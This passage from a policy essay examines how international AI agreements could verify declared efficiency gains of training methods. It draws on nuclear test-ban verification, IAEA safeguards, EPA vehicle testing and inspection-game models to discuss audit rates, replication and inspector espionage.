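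Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the accusations to a failure to account properly for the differences between the sites. Van der Vink and Paine wrote that, with the best estimate of the bias, a few Soviet tests still came out above 150 kilotons, but by no more than random error would explain. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* takes the accusers' side, arguing that the Carter administration adopted the correction to avoid confronting Moscow and so made tests of about 300 kilotons count as legal. Outsiders could not easily settle the matter, because the government kept its values of A and B secret. States that agree on a gain threshold could avoid that difficulty by publishing the baseline recipe and every step of the calculation.

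Officials also misrepresented the random error. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300. A 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or less, and an equal chance of being measured at 600 or more. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a government planning to cheat could not count on the error working in its favour. They wanted a complete test ban, and they accuse its opponents of exaggerating the uncertainty to prevent one. Several technical reviews also found no basis for the charge of Soviet violations.

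A gain threshold would offer less protection against cheating than a threshold checked by seismic estimates, which could err in either direction. When the baseline is frozen, poor tuning of the new method can only lower its measured gain, so a team that wants a low number knows in advance which way the error will go.

### Each side's instruments at the other's test site

President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the rate at which the cable shortens gives the wave's speed. Scientists calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

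This method's estimates also depended on accurate measurement and on which data analysts used. For a test near the limit at a depth of 700 metres, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changed the estimate by about 50 kilotons. For an American test with a known yield of 62 kilotons, 4.5 milliseconds of data gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons. A narrower selection gave 60, but analysts could choose it only because they had experience with that kind of rock.

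In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to test their methods of measuring nuclear explosions together. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories had met in Geneva that year to help the diplomats settle their disagreement over verification. They planned one explosion in each country, which both sides would measure on site.

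Soviet scientists travelled to Nevada for the first explosion, on August 17, 1988, and American scientists took their instruments to Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan for the second, on September 14. A photograph in the center's *JVE at Nevada Test Site* shows US airmen tying down 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment for the flight. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reports that the Soviets even let the Americans drill with their own rig.

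The Nevada result was awkward for the United States. American instruments measured the yield of the American bomb at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140, the yield the Americans had planned. American officials said the test was clearly legal, and the readings were within the 30 percent error they had claimed for CORRTEX. But they had used similar evidence to accuse the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that year that CORRTEX would not be much more accurate than well-calibrated seismic measurements.

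The final protocol, added later to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), allowed both methods. Each side could send its own people and equipment to measure any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. It could also take seismic measurements at designated stations on the other side's territory. For planned yields above 35 kilotons, it could inspect the site to check the other side's description of the test conditions. If the bomb had an unusual layout, the visitors could demand a reference test with a standard layout for comparison. In years when the other side planned no tests above 50 kilotons, they could measure some of its largest tests to stay practised in their methods. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it entered into force that December.

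Two states with a gain threshold could copy much of this.

| Arrangement for nuclear tests | Equivalent for training methods |
|---|---|
| Each side discloses the yields of some past tests | Each side discloses its full measurements of some published methods |
| Visitors bring their own cables and recorders | Visitors bring their own baseline recipe, test text and program for counting operations |
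| Visitors can demand a reference test | Visitors can have a familiar method measured on the same machines |
| The treaty excuses one or two slight, unintended breaches a year | The agreement states a margin of error around the threshold |

A joint trial would also be much cheaper than the Nevada test, which cost 25 million dollars. A thorough comparison of two methods at 1e21 FLOP costs about 100,000 dollars, so American and Chinese teams could each measure 125 published methods for the same amount. They could start with Muon and rotary encoding, on which careful researchers already disagree, and find out why results differ before the measurements involve a company's secret method.

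Such a trial might also build some trust between future inspectors. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the main result of the 1988 experiment was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists.

### Where the comparison with nuclear tests fails

Seismic stations around the world can detect any nuclear explosion of 150 kilotons or more. The United States therefore knew that the Soviet Union was testing and argued only about the size of the bombs. A training run of 1e21 FLOP, by contrast, needs only eight H100s in an ordinary server room and produces no signal that a foreign government could detect. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all computing clusters of that size.

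An on-site measurement of training would also have to run the secret method itself, whereas the CORRTEX cable measured a bomb's yield from outside without revealing its design. Managed access or a sealed environment would therefore matter much more here. A research team also controls how well its method performs in front of the inspectors and could make the gain look smaller by tuning the method badly, which a bomb's designers could not do to an explosion that had already happened.

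In one respect, though, a gain is easier to verify than a yield, because a state with access to the training method can repeat the run, which was impossible with a disputed Soviet explosion. Suppose American inspectors accuse a Chinese laboratory of declaring a gain of 1.15 for a method with a gain of 1.25. They can share the settings that gave 1.25 against the frozen baseline, and Chinese inspectors can run them. An accusation without such a run would deserve little weight, and a rule to that effect would have made the quarrel of the 1980s much harder to sustain.

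### Two drafts of an international agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published its proposed halt to the development of superintelligence in two versions, the paper by Scher and colleagues and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The institute cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent for numerical limits, which it expects to prevent disputes over the meaning of words. The American accusations show that numerical limits can also cause disputes if the parties haven't agreed on how to measure what is being limited.

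The main difference between them is who has power over the inspectors.

| | Draft on the book's website | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
| Who classifies research | A division of a new international agency | A division of the coalition's technical body |
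| Who can overrule the technical staff | A majority of the council | Either council member, by veto |
| Embedded auditors | The agency's own staff | Americans and Chinese |
| Interviews with researchers | The agency's own staff | Americans and Chinese; the researcher's home state may oversee them |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | A majority of the council | Every council member |
| Information about declared training runs | Stays within the agency unless it finds a violation | Goes to the American and Chinese governments |

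In both drafts, the classifying division includes a representative of every member state. It decides which research to ban and which only to monitor, and can move the boundary. The website's *Article VIII* restricts any improvement to frontier methods that would make AI development more efficient, which on a literal reading includes a gain of 1.01. The paper's version restricts only improvements that would dramatically reduce the compute needed or significantly raise capabilities. Under the website's version, the division could classify a method as restricted without measuring its gain, but it would probably want to know it before deciding between monitoring and a ban.

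In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could change the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If a gain threshold of 1.2 proved too lenient, for example, the head could lower it to 1.1 for a month. A majority of the council could keep the new threshold in the website's version, but in the paper's version either the United States or China could restore the old one, perhaps because one of its companies had a method with a gain of 1.15.

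Domestic agencies have the same duties in both drafts. Under the website's *Article IX*, each state's agency would keep in touch with researchers who work close to restricted areas and explain the rules to them, penalize violations severely enough to deter them, and set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. This last duty matters for a gain threshold because a team can't know a method's gain before testing it. The agency would share the reports with the international classifiers, so a national regulator that kept a discovery to itself would break the agreement.

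Both drafts allow inspectors to rerun declared computing work to confirm that an operator described it truthfully, but neither requires anyone to repeat a comparison between two training methods. Negotiators could extend the inspectors' power to cover measuring gains.

Scher and colleagues also propose that training runs above 1e22 FLOP use only techniques from an approved list, and that American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve each run in writing. The list would reduce the damage from an understated gain, because a laboratory that declared 1.15 for a method worth 1.25 could not use it in a large run until the technical body had added it to the list. But the body would still need a way to judge new methods, and a company that wanted approval would have an incentive to present its method as a minor refinement.

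The paper's version would probably produce numbers that Washington and Beijing find more credible, because each government would hear from its own people. Other states might prefer an agency in which they have a vote. The veto is the weakest part of the paper's version. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every council member, so the United States could block an inspection of an American laboratory, and China could block one of a Chinese laboratory.

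### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher's later paper on verification covers many more ways to detect restricted research. It lists 28 mechanisms in four groups and informally ranks those in each group by costs and benefits.

| Group | Mechanisms | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers |
| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | AI-assisted code review |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods |
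| Preventing the spread of dangerous AI systems and methods | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research |

Scher expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects. For declared organizations, he favours automated code review and automated monitoring of what people ask AI models to do. He sees particular value in reviewing the code of large training runs. A state might develop a method secretly on a small cluster, but it would want to use it on its largest clusters, where inspectors could notice something new.

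None of the 28 mechanisms Scher considers involves re-measuring a declared gain. Scher mainly asks whether anyone has done forbidden research at all. The closest mechanism is testing finished models for unexplained improvements. If models keep improving while compute stays under a cap, someone has probably found better methods or data. Scher treats such a result only as a reason to investigate, because researchers cannot yet reliably predict how much a model should improve with given resources.

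States could soon start using whistleblower channels, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed attestations, because these need no new technology. Monitoring what chips are doing needs a good deal of research first. Embedded auditors have a precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

Interviews look manageable because few people work at the frontier. Scher and colleagues put the number of researchers at top AI companies at around 5,000. If two inspectors spent half a day with each researcher once a year, the interviews would take 5,000 inspector-days, or about 23 full-time inspectors. Interviewing all of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences would take more than 300 inspectors.

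Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem. At present, a covert project needs both chips and skilled people, and any of those people might talk. Once AI systems can do the research, the project needs only chips. Interviews and rewards for whistleblowers would then lose much of their value, because fewer people would know about the project. This worry is no longer remote, since AI systems already hold records in the speedrun contest for training small language models. Scher sees one advantage in AI systems replacing researchers, because monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely.

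### Declared gains and undeclared research

Checking a declared gain is a different task from looking for undeclared research, as nuclear safeguards show. An inspector knows which team to visit and which method to run when a gain is declared, but may not know whether undeclared research exists.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They declare their nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations by measuring material and examining records. The inspectors also install seals and cameras so that nobody can move anything unnoticed. Scher and colleagues cite more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals around the world. The basic check is that the uranium that entered a plant, minus what left, is still there. If some is missing, the state has to explain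 why.

Iraq showed the limits of this system. IAEA inspectors visited its declared facilities during the 1980s and found nothing missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it at a nuclear research centre that the IAEA had been visiting. The earlier inspections had checked whether Iraq had diverted its declared material, but Iraq had never declared the programme.

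In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared material and activities. The agency also uses information from governments, including satellite images and documents, as it did with Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. Checking what a country has declared can occasionally expose something hidden, as in 1992, when the IAEA's samples from North Korea showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted.

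Inspectors could track chips somewhat as they track uranium. If they knew how many chips a company owned and how long those chips had run, they could subtract the time used for declared work. But a small error would leave room for a great deal of research. If a company has 100,000 H100s and inspectors cannot account for 1 percent of their time over a year, that leaves 8.8 million chip-hours, enough for about 12,600 training runs of 1e21 FLOP.

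Smaller clusters might not appear in the accounts. Both drafts require registration only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that this limit is meant to leave out most household and personal use. Sixteen H100s can complete a run of 1e21 FLOP in two days and one of 1e22 FLOP in 18 days. So a group could legally own unregistered chips and still have far more compute than many of the innovations behind today's models needed. Requiring registration for clusters of four or more chips would make this harder but would bring many more universities and small companies under inspection.

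An accurate set of declared gains would only modestly reassure other states, because a government that wanted to hide a method with a gain of 2 would not submit it for measurement. It might instead declare thirty small refinements, cooperate fully with foreign inspectors on those, and keep the important method at an undisclosed site.

Reviewing the code of large training runs would force a government that was hiding a method to disguise it, give up using it at scale or build a bigger secret data centre. A secret site with 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 1e24 FLOP in about a month. With a gain of 2, the model would match one trained with 2e24 FLOP by the baseline method, which is twice the limit in the draft agreement.

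### Espionage through inspectors

Sending foreign inspectors into AI laboratories would give governments a new opportunity to steal methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information. Their draft would require a company planning a run above 1e22 FLOP to give inspectors access to all its training code and data. Inspectors could not remove storage devices, but they could still remember the methods they saw and describe them to their governments.

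The fear of spying has some basis in history. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on Iraqi communications. The alleged spying was separate from the search for weapons, but in an AI laboratory the information that inspectors needed would itself be worth stealing.

Mixed inspection teams are one way to make the number credible. Both drafts already require the inspected state and the state that requested a challenge inspection to approve the team. For example, an American, a Chinese and a Brazilian inspector could watch each other as well as the laboratory and sign a joint statement on whether the gain is above the threshold. If one of them refused to sign, other governments would know that the number was in dispute. However, each additional inspector might also learn the method, so a mixed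 team would do better to supervise a sealed measurement than to read the code.

Reciprocal measurement also gives each side a reason not to steal the other's methods. If Chinese inspectors stole a method in San Francisco, China could expect American inspectors to try the same in Hangzhou, or the United States to end the visits. This deterrent is weaker if one country's methods are much better, because that country has more to lose from equal access. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under their agreement. An American government that wanted to keep the lead would have little interest in reciprocity.

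The website's draft protects secrets better because it keeps information about legal training runs inside the agency. But a government that receives only the agency's conclusion has to trust the agency. Under the paper's version, the US and Chinese governments would see everything the technical body knew. A sealed measurement could be a compromise if both governments had examined the machine beforehand, because they could then check the declared gain without receiving the code.

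Researchers might also object to the inspectors because, as Scher warns, governments could misuse verification for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. The website's draft would allow monitoring of some researchers' whereabouts as well as their employment, while the paper's draft mentions only employment. Re-measuring gains intrudes relatively little on researchers, since it requires information about a method and hardly any about a person's life.

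### Control by the leading powers

An international measurer might also serve the interests of the countries with the largest AI industries. In the paper's version, the United States and China would appoint the head of the technical body, adopt its budget and have a veto over its decisions. They might tolerate each other's violations if both wanted to keep developing AI. Other states could join the council's discussions only by invitation.

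Governments would probably also choose a gain threshold that suited them. In 1974 the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons on nuclear tests, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. The United States raised its proposal to 150 after the defence secretary insisted on at least that much. American experts thought they could monitor any of the three limits, and van der Vink and Paine believe the government probably chose the highest because it interfered least with its weapons programme. The limit also took effect only in 1976, which gave both sides almost two years to test larger bombs first. Governments could likewise set a gain threshold high enough that their leading companies' next methods would stay below it, or delay it long enough for the companies to develop better methods first.

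Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement could work without the United States and China, and that a small council can react quickly. Their arrangement also benefits from rivalry, because an American inspector in a Chinese laboratory has every reason to look for the settings that reveal a higher gain, while China's own regulator might not. However, a rival may exaggerate the gain, as American officials did with Soviet tests. The requirement to produce a repeatable run would guard against this, provided that neither side could veto the repetition.

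The website's council of 15 would make a private bargain between two governments harder, but it might also be less able to act against them. An agency can vote to inspect a laboratory in California or Beijing, but if the host government refuses to admit the inspectors, the other members can respond only with sanctions or other pressure. It might help to divide the work, so that the two leading powers could measure each other's methods while other states sent observers and received the results.

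### States without chips

Countries that own few AI chips might have to accept numbers they cannot reproduce. Almost any government could afford to run a tuned comparison at 1e21 FLOP on rented chips, but one at 1e24 FLOP would cost a thousand times more. Poorer countries would also need specialists to judge the tuning, and a company might refuse to give a secret method to so many governments.

Both drafts make access to chips a reward for membership. Only members could own or operate hardware that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, and exporters would normally refuse to supply anyone else. Governments that depend on foreign chips would have a strong reason to join, but some might resent an agreement that lets today's leaders keep their large computing clusters and restricts which improvements others may make. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is similarly unequal. It has 191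 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left and built its own.

The website's draft would give these countries more influence than the paper's would. Every member would have one vote in a yearly conference, which would elect 10 of the 15 council members and oversee the budget. Contributions would follow a scale based on the United Nations scale, so poorer states would pay less. Under the paper's draft, the council members would pay for the regular budget. Other states would not have to contribute to it, but they would have no vote on the council.

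An international body could narrow the gap in practice by training specialists from countries without large AI companies and putting them on mixed teams. It could also publish the complete code and logs from its measurements of public methods. A university in Nairobi could then rerun a sample at 1e20 FLOP, for about 200 dollars per run, and check whether it got the same losses. For secret methods, Kenya's government would still depend on the inspectors' reports, but some of the inspectors could be Kenyan.

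## Combining declaration, sampling and replication

Researchers can measure every result cheaply, a national regulator can demand their logs, and an international body can reassure foreign governments. A rule could use all three in stages, with fewer results reaching each stage because each costs more than the last. Researchers would declare every result. A national body would re-measure a sample of the declarations and every result close to the threshold. An international body would re-measure disputed results and those with the highest stakes, such as a method that a company wants to use in one of the largest legal training runs.

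### One method from declaration to ruling

A company develops an optimizer and measures a gain of 1.15 against a frozen baseline of 1e21 FLOP. The threshold is 1.2. The company declares the figure and submits a signed list of its runs and a fingerprint of the code. Until the authority rules, the company may keep testing the method on small models but may not publish it or use it in a large run.

Because 1.15 is close to the threshold, replication is automatic. The national body assigns an auditor, who has 30 days. The auditor tries 20 combinations of settings and finds that the method needs only 8e20 FLOP with a higher learning rate than the company used. Repeat runs confirm this, so the gain appears to be 1.25.

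The company can accept that figure, but it appeals because the auditor left out the optimizer's own arithmetic, which adds 5 percent to the compute and lowers the gain to 1.19. The case goes to the international body, which sends inspectors from three countries to repeat the search at the company's offices under managed access. They agree with the company that all arithmetic counts, but they also find settings with which the method needs only 7.9e20 FLOP, including the optimizer's arithmetic. The gain is 1.27, and the method becomes restricted research.

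The company pays no fine, because its logs show that it never tried those settings and nothing suggests that it avoided them on purpose. A logged run with the higher learning rate would have been evidence that the company had understated the gain. The authority can restrict the method on the basis of a repeatable run alone, but it needs evidence about the team's conduct to punish anyone.

### How American regulators check cars

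When the United States certifies cars, manufacturers test their own vehicles and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats some of the tests. *EPA vehicle and engine compliance* (Blubaugh, 2021) reports about 600 certificates for cars and light trucks across 36 manufacturers. The agency confirms about 15 percent of all test results, according to EPA's *Fuel Economy and EV Range Testing*. EPA's *Motor Vehicle Emissions and Fuel Economy Compliance (Renewal)* gives 10 to 15 percent, and the government's consumer guide *How Vehicles Are Tested* gives 15 to 20 percent.

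Agency staff choose some vehicles at random and others because of a risk, such as new technology or an earlier problem. If the agency's fuel economy figure disagrees with the manufacturer's, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review of fuel economy and CO2 emission data, testing by the Administrator* requires the agency to test again, up to four times, until one of its results agrees with another or with the manufacturer's. If none do, the agency rejects the vehicle. If a manufacturer's repeat of its own test differs from the first by 3 percent or more, the manufacturer can accept the lower fuel economy instead of testing a third time. A research team could likewise accept the higher gain instead of running another replication.

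The agency can also reject all of a manufacturer's fuel economy data until the manufacturer has explained a discrepancy. A similar power would help with badly tuned methods, because it requires no proof that the company tuned them badly on purpose. If a company had 20 methods awaiting clearance, each worth as much as the disputed one, and the suspension reduced their value by a fifth, the company would lose four times the value of the disputed method.

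Checks of this kind have exposed errors. EPA's *Fuel Economy Label Updates* describes an audit in which Mini Coopers from the production line had more drag and friction than BMW had reported. Hyundai and Kia had to lower the fuel economy figures for most of their 2012 and 2013 models after an investigation. Ford reported an error itself, and the combined figure for one Lincoln hybrid fell from 45 to 38 miles per gallon. A rule with a gain threshold should make it easy for teams to submit such corrections, since honest teams will sometimes find better settings after declaring a result.

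However, the EPA's confirmatory tests could not detect the cheating in Volkswagen's diesels because the agency relied on its standard test cycles. It has since added varied cycles and on-road measurements, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018). Similarly, anyone replicating a gain could wait until the team has submitted its method before choosing the test text and one of the model sizes.

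### How many declarations to re-measure

If the penalty is four times the value of continuing, the chance of being caught (the audit rate times the detection power) must be at least 0.2. If replication exposes half of understated gains, the authority must re-measure 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40 percent, of declarations. If it exposes 80 percent, re-measuring 25 percent of declarations is enough.

| Penalty ÷ value of continuing | Chance needed | Audit rate at power 0.2 | Audit rate at power 0.5 | Audit rate at power 0.8 |
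|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 100% | 40% | 25% |
| 9 | 10% | 50% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 19 | 5% | 25% | 10% | 6.25% |

At the 15 percent rate for cars and a power of 0.8, the chance of catching an understatement is 12 percent, and the penalty would have to be more than seven times the value of continuing.

Checking many declarations lightly may take fewer runs than checking a few thoroughly. In the earlier example of a random search, 20 tries gave a power of 64 percent and 59 tries gave 95 percent. At the audit rates needed for deterrence, the shorter search averages about 6 runs per declaration received and the longer one about 12. But checking more declarations exposes more secret methods to outsiders, and each check has staff costs regardless of the number of runs.

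Mathematicians model this kind of problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain by breaking a rule. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) traces the first serious work to studies that the US arms control agency commissioned in the early 1960s. In one of its examples, ticket inspection in Munich, a passenger who cares only about money is indifferent between paying and dodging the fare when the chance of an inspection equals the fare divided by the fine. For a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, that chance is 5 percent.

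In practice, Munich's ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus thinks one reason is that regular fare dodgers recognized the inspectors in time. Developers could also learn to anticipate audits if the authority always picked large companies or always checked in the spring.

A fixed yearly quota creates a similar problem. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses an inspector who must spread a few visits over many periods while the other side counts them. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the other side obeys the rule until the last visit has been used, after which nothing deters a violation. A regulator with money for 25 replications a year could use them all by October, and a developer who knew this would wait until November to declare. It would be safer to give each declaration a separate 25 percent chance of being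 replicated. With 100 declarations a year, this would usually mean between 16 and 34 replications, so the budget would need some slack.

### Whistleblowers and targeted checks

An authority can catch understatements without training any models if a colleague reports them. If there is a 10 percent chance of such a report, independent of any audit, the audit rate needed at a power of 0.8 falls from 25 to about 14 percent. Rewards could raise that chance. The American securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 percent of penalties, which would be 4 to 12 million dollars on a fine of 40 million. Scher also recommends anonymity, protection against retaliation, and asylum for informants and their families. But if a team never looked for better settings, its members would know little that they could report.

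Targeting can further reduce the number of replications. Avenhaus points out that inspectors have to put more effort into the areas where violators gain the most. For example, 100 declarations might include 20 from companies with a great deal to gain and 80 from groups for which even the minimum fine is 19 times the value of continuing. At a power of 0.8, the authority needs to check a quarter of the first group and a sixteenth of the second. That is 10 replications, compared with 25 if it checked everyone at the higher rate. It could not drop the second group entirely, because companies would then try to get their methods declared through a small university laboratory.

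### Why penalties can't rise without limit

The table suggests that checking very few declarations and imposing very large fines would be even cheaper. With a penalty of 99 times the value of continuing, the authority would need to re-measure only 1.25 percent of declarations at a power of 0.8.

Honest measurements also disagree. Careful teams have put Muon's gain at both 1.1 and 1.4. If one replication in ten contradicts an honest team, and all 100 teams in a year are honest, an audit rate of 25 percent produces two or three wrongful suspicions a year, each with a possible fine of four times the value of continuing. The cheaper policy produces one about every eight years, with a possible fine of 99 times that value. The average burden on honest teams is about the same, but under the cheaper policy one team bears all of it. A judge would be reluctant to ruin researchers over a discrepancy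 that a choice of learning rate might explain, and would demand stronger proof. Fewer dishonest teams would then be fined, which would undo the deterrent effect of the high fine. Some honest researchers might also give up useful work because they could not afford such a fine.

False alarms also give the inspector a reason to stop inspecting. In Avenhaus's model of an arms control agreement, they harm both sides. If every state complied, inspections would produce only false alarms, so the inspector would prefer to stop, and states would then benefit from violating the agreement again. The inspector can avoid this by publicly committing to inspections and announcing in advance what risk of a false alarm it accepts. An authority for training methods could publish its audit rate and promise to investigate a team's conduct only when the replicated gain exceeds the declared one by more than, say,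 10 percent. It could still restrict the method if the difference were smaller.

### Automatic replication near the threshold

Sampling alone would let many borderline results through unchecked. Under the American car rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confirmatory certification testing*, a manufacturer must repeat a test if emissions exceed a set percentage of the limit or the configuration has failed before, unless the agency decides to do the test itself. Results with a declared gain above a set percentage of the threshold could likewise require replication, but someone other than the original team should do it.

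The width of the margin depends on the measurement error. If an honest measurement can be 10 percent too high or too low, a true gain of 1.2 can be measured as low as 1.08 (1.2 × 0.9). Every declared gain from 1.08 up to the threshold would then go to replication.

| Declared gain | Possible true gain | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.95 to 1.17 | Cleared, unless the random draw picks it |
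| 1.15 | 1.05 to 1.28 | Automatic replication |
| 1.19 | 1.08 to 1.32 | Automatic replication |
| 1.25 | 1.14 to 1.39 | Restricted, but the team can ask for a replication |

The authority should use the highest gain that someone outside the team can reproduce. Averaging the team's figure with the replicator's would reward poor tuning.

A dishonest team would respond by declaring 1.07 instead of 1.19, but it would have to distort its measurement more. To make a true gain of 1.25 look like 1.2, the team has to waste about 4 percent of the new method's compute, and to make it look like 1.08, it has to waste 16 percent. A replicator is more likely to find settings that expose the larger gap. The authority would still need to check a random sample of results below the margin, and it could use the table above to set the sampling rate.

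The workload looks manageable. If 15 of 100 declarations a year fall within the margin and 75 below it, the authority would replicate all 15 and about 19 of the others. A thorough replication at 1e21 FLOP costs roughly 100,000 dollars, so the total would be about 3.4 million dollars a year. But the margin works only if the error is fairly small. With an error of 20 percent, the margin would start at 0.96 and include even the slightest improvement. Published estimates for rotary encoding range from 1.1 to 1.7, so laboratories would need a common baseline recipe and tuning procedure before a 10 percent error became realistic.

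### Results that nobody declares

Auditors sample only declared results. If an understated declaration has a 20 percent chance of discovery and an undeclared method has a 5 percent chance, a dishonest team will not declare the method. Auditing more declarations could even make concealment more common. At a 5 percent chance of discovery, deterring concealment would take a penalty of 19 times the value of continuing. A penalty that heavy is easier to justify for an undeclared method than for a low figure, because differences between honest measurements can explain a low figure but not a missing declaration. The team might still say that it had thought the change too trivial to measure.

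Car makers can't avoid scrutiny by staying silent, because they can't legally sell a car model without a certificate. The closest equivalent for AI is the list of approved techniques that Scher and colleagues propose for large training runs. With such a list, a hidden method would be of little use at declared sites. To find undeclared sites, they suggest financial intelligence on chip rentals and hiring, and sting operations against chip owners willing to rent to covert projects. These measures would do little to find a group that owns eight chips and hires nobody.

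### Rulings that come too late

With 30 days for the national replication and perhaps 60 for an appeal, the case above would take three months. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a paper on inspection games, introduces a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. For a training method, a reasonable choice is the time needed to finish the first large model that uses it. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there would be almost no room for delay.

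The company in the example had to wait, which is safe but hard on honest teams. Under car rules, the agency can instead issue a conditional certificate while its tests are still under way, and suspend the certificate if the car fails. A manufacturer that starts production on that basis agrees in advance to recall the cars. An AI company could agree to withdraw any model trained with a method that later failed, but its engineers would retain what they had learned.

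Delay weakens deterrence only slightly. Even if a caught team kept everything it had gained, the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating in the earlier example would rise only from 20 to 25 percent. Delay does more harm to containment, because the method may have spread to other laboratories by the time of the ruling, and a fine will not reverse that.

AI agents could greatly increase the number of declarations. If the number rose tenfold and the budget stayed at 34 replications, the authority could check only 3.4 percent of them. At a power of 0.8, the penalty would have to be about 36 times the value of continuing. Charging developers for replications would let the budget grow with the workload, but auditors and chips might still be scarce.

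### A state that protects its developers

The arrangement fails if a government wants its companies to pass. The national body could assign a careless auditor, find nothing and clear the method. The company would have no reason to appeal, so the case would never reach the international body as a dispute.

The international body would therefore have to choose some cases itself, as the European Commission can now do with cars that national authorities have approved. Suppose it re-measured a random 10 percent of the results that each country had cleared, and each re-measurement had an 80 percent chance of detecting a false clearance. Any one false clearance would then have an 8 percent chance of being exposed. A government that falsely cleared ten methods would have a 57 percent chance of being caught at least once, rising to 81 percent for twenty methods. Random checks would thus work fairly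 well against habitual leniency, but they would probably miss a single false clearance for a country's most valuable method.

The inspectors would also need access. Scher suggests international search warrants, partly because countries may police themselves laxly. The warrants would need approval from an international judge whose appointment the host country has accepted, which could protect the host from speculative searches by a rival. But a government that had helped to hide a method could still refuse the inspectors entry.

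Fines do little to deter a government, so it has to fear sanctions or the collapse of the agreement instead. Avenhaus's condition for states has the same form as the one for companies. If a government expects to lose only as much from exposure as it gains from cheating, the chance of detection has to exceed 50 percent. At a power of 0.8, the international body would have to re-measure about 63 percent of that country's results. It probably wouldn't have the resources to do this for every small refinement, but it could re-measure every method that a company wanted to use in a training run near the legal limit.
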